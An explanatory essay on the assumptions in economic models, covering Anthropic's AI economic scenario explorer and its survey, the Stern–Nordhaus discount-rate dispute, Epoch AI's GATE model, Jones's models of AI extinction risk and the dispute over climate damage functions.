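Anthropic's page reports that average wages rise in all three scenarios. That finding holds at the default of 3, but the default is not far from the values below which average wages fall. Under the paper's equations, those values at full employment are about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and about 2 in the extreme one.

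The evidence for 3 is thin. Korinek and colleagues started from a value of about 6, based on work by the economists Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. They halved it because much of the evidence supports a lower value and because the original model describes adjustments that take decades. They acknowledge that even 3 is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. But they defend it by arguing that the capital is mostly computing equipment, which companies finance on a world market and build in a year or two. Epoch AI made the opposite judgement in GATE, where it is harder to add chips than ordinary capital.

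The results depend heavily on these hidden settings, as a less favourable combination shows. Korinek and colleagues kept the substantial scenario's capability, adoption and productivity, but set ε to 1 and took autonomy, new tasks and job searches from the extreme scenario. GDP still rose by 7.2 per cent, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of what GDP would have been without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would have taken 84 per cent of the economy's gain.

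Wage rigidity, written ξ, determines whether cognitive workers suffer mainly through lower pay or lost jobs. When demand for their work drops, they can all keep their jobs only if their wage falls to a lower level. ξ is the fraction of the gap between the actual wage and that level that remains after a year. At the default of 0.5, half the gap closes each year.

In the extreme scenario, fully flexible wages (ξ = 0) would cut cognitive workers' pay to 42 per cent below the no-AI path but leave only 2.6 per cent of them unemployed. With very rigid wages (ξ = 0.9), their pay would be 2.8 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent would be unemployed. Between the two cases, unemployment in the whole economy would rise from 3.1 to 15.2 per cent, while GDP would change much less, from 37 to 29 per cent above the no-AI path. The scenario's 11.9 per cent unemployment therefore depends heavily on ξ,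 for which Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value. Employers rarely cut existing staff's pay, which suggests a value near 0.9, but new hires' wages adjust quickly. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 partly because wages have become more flexible in past crises, such as those of 2009 and 2020.

It is unclear how many of these settings an ordinary user can change. Korinek and colleagues describe the parameters that the survey did not cover, then write that explorer users "can set these values freely". But Anthropic invites users to answer the five questions, and the text of its page mentions no control for capital supply, wage rigidity, new tasks or the speed of hiring. A user who only answers the questions would have no reason to suspect that a different assumption about investors could make average wages fall instead of rise.

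### What the survey measured

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults between 11 and 23 August 2026. Of these, 52 per cent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39 per cent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40 per cent thought AI would never make one.

The median answers show high expectations of the technology and moderate expectations of its use. By these answers, AI will be able to do six of the eight tasks, people will use it for 40 per cent of what it can do, and it will shorten a suitable task by about a third. In the same answers, about half of AI's work will be automation, and a displaced worker will need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

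The implied economic outcomes are based on a much smaller group, the 3,259 people who answered all five items. Morning Consult asked each person about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random, and Korinek and colleagues used only the answers about 2030 to set parameters. They also left out anyone who answered "not sure" to a whole item, so people with firm opinions may be overrepresented. The middle half of the implied GDP gains runs from 3 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's page gives the typical result as 10 per cent higher GDP and unemployment of around 5 per cent, although the medians in the paper are 8.6 and 4.6 per cent.

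Two of the questions are weak guides to 2030. The productivity question is about how much time *today's* AI saves on a task that suits it, but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030. Users who expect AI to improve would probably give a higher number for 2030.

The capability question may bias results in the other direction, by overstating how much work AI will be able to do. Korinek and colleagues also asked employed people what share of their working time goes to tasks that AI will, by 2030, be able to do about as well as they can. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 per cent, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 per cent. Using the lower figure would cut the productivity gain implied by a typical cognitive worker's answers by about 60 per cent. The task list gives a Nobel-level discovery the same weight as routine emails, although the two take up very different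 shares of the working day.

The model calculated GDP, wages and unemployment from respondents' answers, so respondents did not forecast these themselves. Some news coverage attributed the model's results to them, such as a 2026 report by the radio station Michigan Public, which said the average respondent "projects" a significant boost in economic growth. A person could expect capable, widely used AI and still doubt that growth would reach 5 per cent, for instance because they expect a recession.

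### What reviewers changed and what they still dispute

Anthropic names 18 outside economists who commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura, and says that it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several reviewers pointed out that AI could raise the return to capital, and several others that wages could diverge between the occupations AI affects and the rest. Anthropic added both effects to the model in response. With a fixed return to capital, average wages in the extreme scenario would be 30 per cent higher instead of 9.7 per cent.

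Anthropic also lists open objections to the model and agrees that many of them describe real limitations. One is that the model does not track individual workers. People who switch groups immediately earn the full wage of their new group, so in the extreme scenario a programmer who becomes an electrician earns about 50 per cent more than former colleagues who stayed. In studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20 per cent of their earnings when they find new jobs, and those who change occupation lose the most. The model therefore probably understates how much displaced workers lose.

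Some reviewers questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink. The model's low elasticity of substitution across tasks makes shrinkage likely. When AI makes workers faster, customers buy more of their work, but not enough to keep all of them busy. With a high enough elasticity, the same gain in speed could create jobs in those occupations.

Other reviewers thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, research receives a share of GDP that does not depend on AI, so AI helps research mainly by making the economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. New ideas also don't improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues call the effect "likely a lower bound". Anthropic's page says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, but the model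 has no mechanism for this. Users have to decide how far self-improvement will go and reflect that in their answers on capability and productivity.

Reviewers also disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some saw the extreme case as a thought experiment, while others felt the modest case already understates what is visible in the data. Korinek and colleagues expect data from the next year or two to help tell the scenarios apart.

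### Doubts about demand and double-digit growth

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, notes that the model lacks a demand side. It calculates what the economy can produce and assumes that someone buys it. But people who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where nearly 12 per cent of workers are unemployed and almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. In the short run, it could instead make the results too pessimistic, since the model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres.

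Nolan also reports on an essay by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll was one of the 18 reviewers and co-wrote the work behind the model's capital supply. In Moll's view, an explosion in growth would require five things:

- Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has.
- People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
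- There would have to be enough demand for all the new output.
- No major cyber incident could derail trust and investment.
- AI would have to improve itself through automated research.

The explorer asks users directly about only the first. The model's fixed elasticity largely settles the second, and the model assumes the third and fourth. The fifth is up to the user's judgement. A user can therefore produce 15 per cent growth without considering most of the reasons Moll gives for doubting it.

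Moll suspects that AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. Nolan supports this caution with data from the payments company Ramp, which show that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by just 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 per cent. These data are only indirect evidence about the explorer's adoption parameter, because a business can pay for AI and use it for very little of its work. But they suggest that growth in adoption will have to come increasingly from heavier use within firms.

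Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, has taken a middle position. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a public discussion in September 2026, reports his argument that the parts of the economy AI cannot automate may prevent explosive growth. The other speaker, Peter McCrory, who is Anthropic's chief economist and co-wrote the paper, estimated that current models and patterns of use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Furman thought even that would require rethinking monetary and budget forecasts.

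### A model built by an AI company

Anthropic sells the kind of AI whose effects the explorer calculates, and several of the model's inputs come from data on its own product. The starting value for capability is based on records of how people use Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The modest scenario's autonomy value is similar to the share of Claude conversations in which users hand over a whole task. Korinek and colleagues treat these records as a stand-in for AI use in general, although Claude's users may not be typical. They were more cautious about productivity. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude conversations estimated the gain per task at 1.6 in logarithms (a nearly fivefold speed-up), but they started from about a quarter of that, in line with field trials and evidence from leading firms.

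The company's public statements do not all support the same scenario. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year, which is close to the extreme scenario. In July, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as "publicly straddling two positions", with McCrory finding no disruption in the job market so far and Amodei warning that it was coming. Jack Clark, the co-founder who directed the explorer project, told NPR that the technology would improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think. Clark also said that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and Michigan Public quoted the advice that followed, which was that policymakers "should get ready to spend".

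The explorer leaves out taxes, benefits and other policy responses, so users cannot test that advice with it, or the "token tax" that McCrory discussed with Furman. This charge on AI use would discourage excessive automation, and McCrory compared it to a carbon tax.

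## Why did economists fight over the discount rate, and where does it enter AI models?

The right level for a carbon tax depends on how much people today should give up to spare others harm a century from now. Economists express that judgement through a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains the idea with a loan. At 3 per cent interest, someone who borrows £100 today repays £103 in a year, so £103 a year from now has a "present value" of £100.

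The discount rate became the centre of a public dispute in October 2006, when the British government published a review of climate economics by Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Stern concluded that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5 per cent of world output every year, against about 1 per cent for sharp emission cuts. He used a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, while Nordhaus, whose DICE model supported much slower cuts, used about 5.5 per cent. Nordhaus (2006) argued in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's recommendations "depend decisively on the assumption of a near-zero social discount rate".

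Compound interest turns a gap of four percentage points into an enormous difference over a long period:

| When a $1 million loss occurs | Value today at 1.4% (Stern) | Value today at 2% | Value today at 5.5% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $870,000 | $820,000 | $585,000 |
| In 50 years | $499,000 | $372,000 | $69,000 |
| In 100 years | $249,000 | $138,000 | $4,700 |
| In 200 years | $62,000 | $19,000 | $22 |

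At Stern's discount rate, a government should pay up to $249,000 today to prevent a $1 million loss in 100 years, but at Nordhaus's rate it should pay no more than $4,700, about a fiftieth as much. If the loss is only ten years away, the two amounts differ by a factor of 1.5.

### The Ramsey formula

Both economists built their rates from the same formula, which goes back to work by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

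r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the consumption discount rate, which applies to goods or dollars, and δ is pure time preference, which applies to wellbeing itself. The term ηg multiplies curvature, η, by the growth of consumption per person, g, and so gives less weight to dollars that go to richer people. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

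| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Pure time preference explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, though it gets most of the attention in accounts of the dispute. Curvature and growth explain the other 2.7 points. Someone who shared Stern's view of δ could still arrive at Nordhaus's rate by choosing an η of 2.7 and expecting growth of 2 per cent.

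### Ethics or market behaviour?

Stern treated δ and η as ethical choices. He held that a person's suffering is no less bad because it happens in 2106 instead of 2006. Ramsey had already called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. The only reason Stern accepted for a positive δ was that humanity might die out from some unrelated cause, leaving nobody to benefit. A δ of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century.

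Nordhaus inferred his numbers from how households and firms save and invest, which reveals how they trade the present against the future. A model that doesn't match this behaviour will misdescribe the economy. Another, more practical argument is that the money could be invested elsewhere. If other investments earn 5.5 per cent a year, $4,700 invested today grows to $1 million in a century. A government that spends $249,000 today to prevent a $1 million loss a century from now could have left its descendants far richer by investing that money instead.

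The argument works only if somebody makes that investment, maintains it for a hundred years and pays the proceeds to the people whom climate change harms. No institution does this. Market rates also reflect how living people plan their own lives, which is weak evidence of what they owe to people not yet born. These rates also vary with risk. Returns of 5 or 6 per cent come mainly from risky assets such as company shares, while safe government bonds have paid much less.

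Critics of the ethical approach replied that it leads to absurd advice. The Cato Institute (2006), a libertarian think tank, reported one such objection by the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. If δ is 0.1 per cent and investments return 4 per cent a year, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5 per cent of GDP. Britain was saving about 15 per cent. In the simple model behind this figure, the best saving rate is

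(R − δ)/(ηR),

where R is the return on investment. With δ at 0.1, η at 1 and R at 4, the result is 3.9/4, or 97.5 per cent.

The Cato Institute presented this as a case against treating generations equally, but much of the result comes from η. If η is 3 and δ stays at 0.1 per cent, the saving rate drops to 33 per cent. The simple model also leaves out technological progress, which makes later generations richer without any saving. Stern's values imply a long-run saving rate of about 33 per cent of output in a textbook growth model that includes such progress, with capital earning a third of income and wearing out at 5 per cent a year. That rate is high, but some countries have reached it.

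Nordhaus gave another example, quoted in the Cato Institute's *nordhaus vs stern*. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cut world output by 0.01 per cent a year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, it would be worth paying 15 per cent of the world's yearly consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle today.

The result is so large because growth cancels out when η is 1. People in 2200 will be richer, so they lose more dollars, but each dollar matters proportionally less to them. Only δ then discounts the loss, and at 0.1 per cent a year it does so very slowly. In a simplified calculation with a constant population and steady growth, the acceptable payment is nearly $4 trillion with Stern's values and about $150 million with Nordhaus's. Most people would find $4 trillion too much, perhaps partly because nobody could be sure that such a harm would occur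 two centuries ahead, or that a single payment would remove it.

High curvature (η) expresses a strong aversion to inequality, so it favours the poor over the rich. If future people will be richer, it also favours the present over the future. The Cato Institute concluded that admirers of John Rawls, the philosopher who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare, should embrace a high discount rate. That follows only if future people are better off. For a group whose consumption falls by 1 per cent a year, perhaps because of climate change, a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of 2 give a discount rate of −1.9 per cent, so their future losses count for more than equal losses today. Models with one average household, such as the global version of DICE, cannot represent such a group.

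### What experts recommend, and why rates may fall over time

Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists with expertise in discounting for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommendation for long-term public projects was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. Their views on δ were more divided. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent. Most didn't simply apply the Ramsey formula. The experts' average answers for δ, η and growth would give a rate of about 3.4 per cent, but they recommended 2.3 per cent on average.

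In a 2023 follow-up survey by Nesje and colleagues, philosophers and economists supported similar paths for climate policy but gave different reasons. People can therefore agree on a rate while disagreeing about the values behind it. Over 90 per cent of the economists in the 2018 survey could accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent, but that is a wide range. A $1 million loss in 100 years is worth $370,000 today at 1 per cent and $52,000 at 3 per cent.

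The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4 or 5.5 per cent, the expected present value of a $1 million loss in 100 years is the average of $249,000 and $4,700, or about $127,000. A single rate of 2.1 per cent gives the same answer, although the average of the two rates is 3.45 per cent. The high rate contributes less to the average present value at longer horizons, so the equivalent single rate falls from 3.4 per cent for a loss next year to 3.2 per cent at ten years and 1.8 per cent at 200.

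In 2001 Weitzman applied this method to the opinions of 2,160 economists, whose average rate was 4 per cent. The resulting schedule began at 4 per cent for the next few years and fell to zero beyond 300 years. The British Treasury has used falling rates since 2003, starting at 3.5 per cent and ending at 1 per cent.

Weitzman's method suits uncertainty about facts, such as future returns on capital, better than disagreement about ethics. We will eventually observe those returns, but no observation will show whether Stern or Nordhaus was right about δ, so averaging their views is more a political compromise than a forecast.

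### From $21 to $190 a tonne, and then to nothing

American regulators have to compare the costs of a rule with its benefits, and for rules that cut emissions the benefits depend on the social cost of carbon. In 2010 a group of federal agencies published the first common estimates, using DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND. For a tonne emitted that year, the average estimate was $5 at a discount rate of 5 per cent, $21 at 3 per cent and $35 at 2.5 per cent. The models and emissions were the same in every case, so the sevenfold range came from the discount rate alone. Agencies treated $21 as the central value.

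Later versions of the models raised the figures. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group, and agencies began to count only damage inside the United States and to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. These changes cut the cost to between $1 and $7. The Biden administration returned to counting worldwide damage in 2021, with an interim value of $51, and in December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a central estimate of about $190, using a discount rate of 2 per cent.

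| Cost of a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars | 5% | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim estimates, 2021 | $14 | $51 | $76 | – | – |
| EPA estimates, 2023 | – | – | $120 | $190 | $340 |

The lower discount rate did more than the new science to raise the official number from $51 to $190. Both sets of figures include one for a rate of 2.5 per cent. At that rate, new estimates of climate damage and other revisions raised the cost from $76 to $120, a factor of about 1.6. The change in the discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4.

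The EPA based its 2 per cent rate on interest rates on government bonds, which had fallen for decades, rather than on Stern's ethics. To match those interest rates, it set δ at 0.2 per cent and η at 1.24 for its central estimate. These values are much closer to Stern's than to those Nordhaus used in 2007. Barrage and Nordhaus responded to the same fall in interest rates when they lowered δ in DICE. The EPA also treated future growth as uncertain, so its effective rate falls over time, for reasons like Weitzman's.

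In January 2025 President Trump again dissolved the group of agencies by executive order, withdrew its estimates and told the EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from its decisions. In May 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law requires it. The government is also repealing some of the rules that relied on such values. *Environmental Protection Agency*, a notice issued on 1 October 2026 by the GAO, Congress's audit office, covers the EPA's partial repeal of carbon standards for power plants. An analysis without a social cost of carbon in effect values the harm from each tonne at zero, which is lower than any of the official estimates above, including those that used a 7 per cent discount rate.

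### GATE's discount slider

GATE has a slider labelled "consumption discount rate", with a range of 3 to 7 per cent and a default of 5. Epoch AI supports the range with two publications on social discount rates. Moore and colleagues (2004) recommend 3.5 per cent, and Zhuang and colleagues (2007) report that developed countries tend to use 3 to 7 per cent. Governments apply social discount rates to dollars, so these figures are values of r.

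In GATE's equations, however, the number discounts wellbeing, which makes it δ. Epoch AI explains that at 5 per cent the *utility* from next year's consumption counts for 95 per cent as much as that from the same consumption today, which matches the equations but not the label. The online documentation keeps the same label, default and supporting publications, so the mismatch remains.

The model adds ηg to δ, where g is the growth rate of consumption. With δ at 5 per cent and η at its default of 1.45, the planner's actual consumption discount rate is 9.35 per cent when consumption grows by 3 per cent a year, and 34 per cent when it grows by 20 per cent.

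| Setting | r at 3% growth | r at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 3%, η = 1.45 (slider at its lowest) | 7.35% | 32% |
| δ = 5%, η = 1.45 (defaults) | 9.35% | 34% |
| δ = 7%, η = 1.45 (slider at its highest) | 11.35% | 36% |
| δ = 5%, η = 1 | 8% | 25% |
| δ = 5%, η = 2 | 11% | 45% |
| δ = 0.65%, η = 1.45 (outside the slider's range) | 5% | 30% |

The slider doesn't go low enough for a user to test Stern's view of future generations. At its lowest setting, the wellbeing of someone living 100 years from now counts for 5 per cent as much as the same wellbeing today. At the default it counts for less than 1 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under Stern's δ. Even Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent is below the slider's range. Some macroeconomists use a δ of 4 or 5 per cent, so there is a case for the default, but the publications that Epoch AI cites don't support it.

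A lower δ speeds up AI investment in GATE because it reduces r, the return that an investment has to beat. The mislabelled slider therefore probably makes GATE's default results more cautious than Epoch AI intended. An r of 5 per cent at ordinary growth would require a δ of about 0.65 per cent, and the planner would then invest even more. In the default run, the planner already invests far more in AI than firms actually do. Correcting the slider would widen that gap, so setting δ too low cannot be the cause.

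The table also shows why curvature matters more in AI models than it did in the climate dispute. Raising η from 1 to 2 adds two percentage points to the discount rate when growth is 2 per cent, but twenty when growth is 20 per cent. Even at 20 per cent growth, moving the discount slider across its whole range changes r by only four points. With growth that fast, people a few years ahead would be so much richer that an extra dollar would do them little good. At the default settings, a payoff of $1 million five years away is worth about $640,000 today if growth is 3 per cent, but only $231,000 if growth is 20 per cent.

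Epoch AI bases η on people's behaviour rather than on ethics. It cites a meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates of how readily households shift consumption over time. The mean US estimate implies an η of about 1.7, but Epoch AI chose a lower value because the study found that people in richer countries shift consumption more readily. GATE users can set η from 1 to 6. Epoch AI explains the setting as an attitude to risk. For example, someone with an η of 2 would be indifferent between keeping their current consumption and an even chance of doubling it or losing a third. GATE's default run contains no uncertainty, so η affects only how the planner spreads consumption over time.

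### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applied the same parameter to a much larger risk, human extinction. Jones, a Stanford economist who later co-wrote Anthropic's paper, imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that society uses it but also has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones called the risk figures "completely made up" and used them to find out what the decision to use such an AI depends on.

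Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

growth > risk × value of a year of life,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the value is about 6. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, society should keep using the AI until the value reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because more consumption adds less to their lives while death would cost them more. Curvature determines how fast it rises.

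| η | Rise in consumption before society should stop | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

If η is 1, the value of a year of life grows only with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become 55 times richer before it reaches 10. If η is 2, it grows roughly in line with consumption, and a 57 per cent rise in consumption is enough. Pure time preference doesn't affect these results, because it scales the gain and the loss equally. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the stopping point falls to 5, below today's value of 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, whether η is 1 or 2.

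Jones then considered a single decision about whether society should adopt an AI that might kill everyone at the moment of adoption. In one case the AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent, and in another it makes consumption infinite at once. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case. Jones also calculated this limit for an AI that cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

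| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is above 1, consumption cannot raise wellbeing above a ceiling, so with an η of 2, infinite wealth is only slightly more attractive than 10 per cent growth. Longer lives avoid this ceiling because they add years rather than consumption within each year, and that makes much larger risks acceptable. GATE's default of 1.45 lies in the range where the largest acceptable risk changes quickly with η. For 10 per cent growth with no change in deaths, Jones's formula puts that risk at 11 per cent with GATE's default and 7 per cent with the 1.7 that Epoch AI derived from American estimates.

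A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk from AI. Jones reduced time preference, net of the birth rate, from 1 to −0.45 per cent, which gives future generations much more weight. With infinite consumption and an η of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI left the death rate unchanged, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. In the climate dispute, by contrast, a lower δ always favoured faster emission cuts.

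That 91 per cent figure is a good reason not to treat the model as a guide to policy. It depends partly on population growth, which occurs because people live longer while births continue at the same rate. However, in a simpler example Jones gave without population growth, doubling everyone's lifespan still justified a 50 per cent risk. The calculation also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Many people would consider extinction worse, since it also prevents all later generations from existing. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

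*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the values that Americans place on their own survival to spending on AI safety. By those values, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. The case for preventing a danger to people now alive can hold without a low discount rate, which Stern's case for rapid emission cuts needed because most of the harm lay far ahead.

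GATE's planner faces no risk of extinction, so its users cannot explore this trade-off. Users of Anthropic's explorer can't either, although Jones helped to build the model. Korinek and colleagues say they leave out catastrophic risks, among other things, and they don't model saving decisions. The explorer therefore does not need δ or η, and its supply of capital does not depend on how fast people expect to get richer. In a Ramsey model with GATE's η, increasing consumption growth from 2 to 15 per cent a year would raise the return that savers demand by about 19 percentage points.

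## Why are climate damage functions disputed, and what plays their part in AI models?

Before climate modellers can discount a future loss to today's money, they have to estimate it, which they do with a damage function. Nobody has observed an industrial economy on a planet 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation, let alone 6 °C, so modellers fit the function to evidence from smaller temperature differences and extend it to larger ones. Builders of AI models face a similar problem. They need a curve for economies in which machines do nearly all the work, but their evidence comes from economies in which machines do some of it.

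### DICE's curve and Weitzman's

DICE calculates the loss from warming by multiplying the square of the warming by a coefficient, which was 0.00236 in the 2016 version. Barrage and Nordhaus raised it to 0.003467 in 2023, which increases the loss at every temperature by 47 per cent.

The new coefficient comes from an estimated loss at a single temperature, 3 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus took 1.6 per cent of output from a synthesis of published estimates. They added 1 per cent for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and half a per cent, by judgement, for harms that the studies leave out, for a total of 3.1 per cent. The rest of the curve follows from the assumption that damage grows with the square of warming. That assumption alone makes the loss at 6 °C four times the loss at 3 °C.

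Some older estimates compare the incomes of places with different climates today and treat the difference as the effect of warming. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that regional differences at one moment reveal nothing about the effect of warming the whole planet. One reason is that a hot region can now buy grain from cooler ones, but global warming would heat those regions too.

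In 2012 Martin Weitzman, whose work on uncertain discount rates appears above, proposed a different curve:

share of output lost = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754),

where T is warming in °C. The first term in T closely follows the DICE of the time. The second is tiny at low temperatures and enormous at high ones.

| Warming | DICE, 2016 | DICE, 2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
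| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

Weitzman had no data for 6 °C either. He chose the second term so that the world would lose half its output at that temperature, which he thought more believable in a climate so unlike today's than a loss of less than a tenth. Evidence from the warming so far cannot show which curve is right, because the curves are nearly the same up to 3 °C.

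The difference matters even if 6 °C is unlikely. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance of 3 °C of warming and a one in ten chance of 6 °C. The expected loss is 4.1 per cent of output with the 2023 DICE curve and 7.6 per cent with Weitzman's.

This disagreement is about the shape of the damage curve, which is a structural assumption, so a slider for the DICE coefficient would not let a user explore it. Raising the coefficient to 0.0139 would produce a loss of half of output at 6 °C, but it would also raise the loss at 3 °C to 12.5 per cent, four times what Weitzman assumed. The disagreement is also one reason the economist Robert Pindyck rejects models like DICE altogether.

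### Does a hot year do lasting harm?

From about 2010, economists turned to weather records. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared each country's growth in hotter and cooler years. Comparing a country with itself avoids the main weakness of comparing different places, because its soil and institutions hardly change from one year to the next. They found that growth peaks at an average temperature of about 13 °C and falls more and more steeply above that. Their estimates imply that if emissions stay high, average world income in 2100 will be 23 per cent lower than without further warming.

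Weather is still an imperfect substitute for climate. Farmers can switch crops over thirty years of warming but not in response to one hot summer, which makes lasting warming less harmful than a series of unexpected hot summers. Lasting drought, however, does more harm per year than a single dry year, because the reservoirs that carry a region through one year eventually run out.

Most of the gap between this result and DICE comes from a different question, which is whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth. Suppose the climate warms once and then stays at the new temperature:

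- If warming affects only the level of output, output might fall 1 per cent below its previous path and stay 1 per cent below it.
- If warming affects growth permanently, output might lose a further 1 per cent every year. After 50 years it would be 39 per cent below its previous path.
- If growth suffers for ten years and then recovers, the gap stops widening at just under 10 per cent.

All three versions have the same 1 per cent loss in the first year. To tell them apart, researchers have to detect small effects on growth many years after each change in temperature, while recessions, wars and commodity prices affect growth far more.

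The choice of damage function can change the policy a model recommends. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* put damage estimates by Burke and colleagues into a DICE-type model and found that limiting warming to about 2 °C was optimal across a wide set of damage functions. The original versions of DICE recommended allowing considerably more warming.

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig arrived at much larger losses in a 2024 working paper by using global temperature instead of each country's own. They estimated that 1 °C of global warming cuts world GDP by 12 per cent, and a later version puts the long-run loss above 20 per cent. They argue that a warm year for the planet brings more extreme weather in many places at once. Studies that compare countries in the same year miss any harm that all of them share. But the planet has only one temperature record, so their method relies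 on a few dozen yearly observations. Anything else that affected the world economy in warm years could distort the result.

A third group of researchers adds up harms from physical models of floods, crops, labour and so on. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, 2023) uses this approach and estimates a loss of 10 to 12 per cent of GDP at 3 °C, excluding tipping points, health and biodiversity. That is more than three times the DICE figure for the same temperature. Even moderate revisions affect official figures. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, replacing only the 2016 DICE damage function raised the social cost of carbon from $59 to $80 a tonne.

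### The Kotz study and the central banks

In April 2024 *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They divided each country into regions, about 20 on average, and measured how temperature and rainfall affected growth for up to ten years afterwards. They projected that incomes by mid-century would be 19 per cent lower than they would be without further climate change. The damage would come to $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C.

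The 19 per cent loss is relative to what incomes would otherwise be in the future, not to today's incomes. If incomes grew by 2 per cent a year without the loss, they would be 67 per cent higher after 26 years. With the loss, they would be 36 per cent higher.

The study projected a loss of 62 per cent in 2100 with high emissions. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, these numbers were about three times higher than previous estimates, and an anonymous reviewer for the journal said they had "a hard time in believing the results". The reviewer later approved the paper.

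In November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, replaced the damage function in its climate scenarios with the one from the Kotz study (NGFS, 2024). Banks use these scenarios to test how they would cope with warming and with climate policy. Projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5 per cent of world GDP to 7–15 per cent, depending on the scenario.

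The NGFS attributed most of this increase to the lasting effect of each climate shock, rather than to the new function's extra weather variables. It also stopped using some deliberately pessimistic settings that it had adopted because it thought the old function was too mild. In the scenarios that had used those settings, the new function therefore raised losses by more than the published comparison shows.

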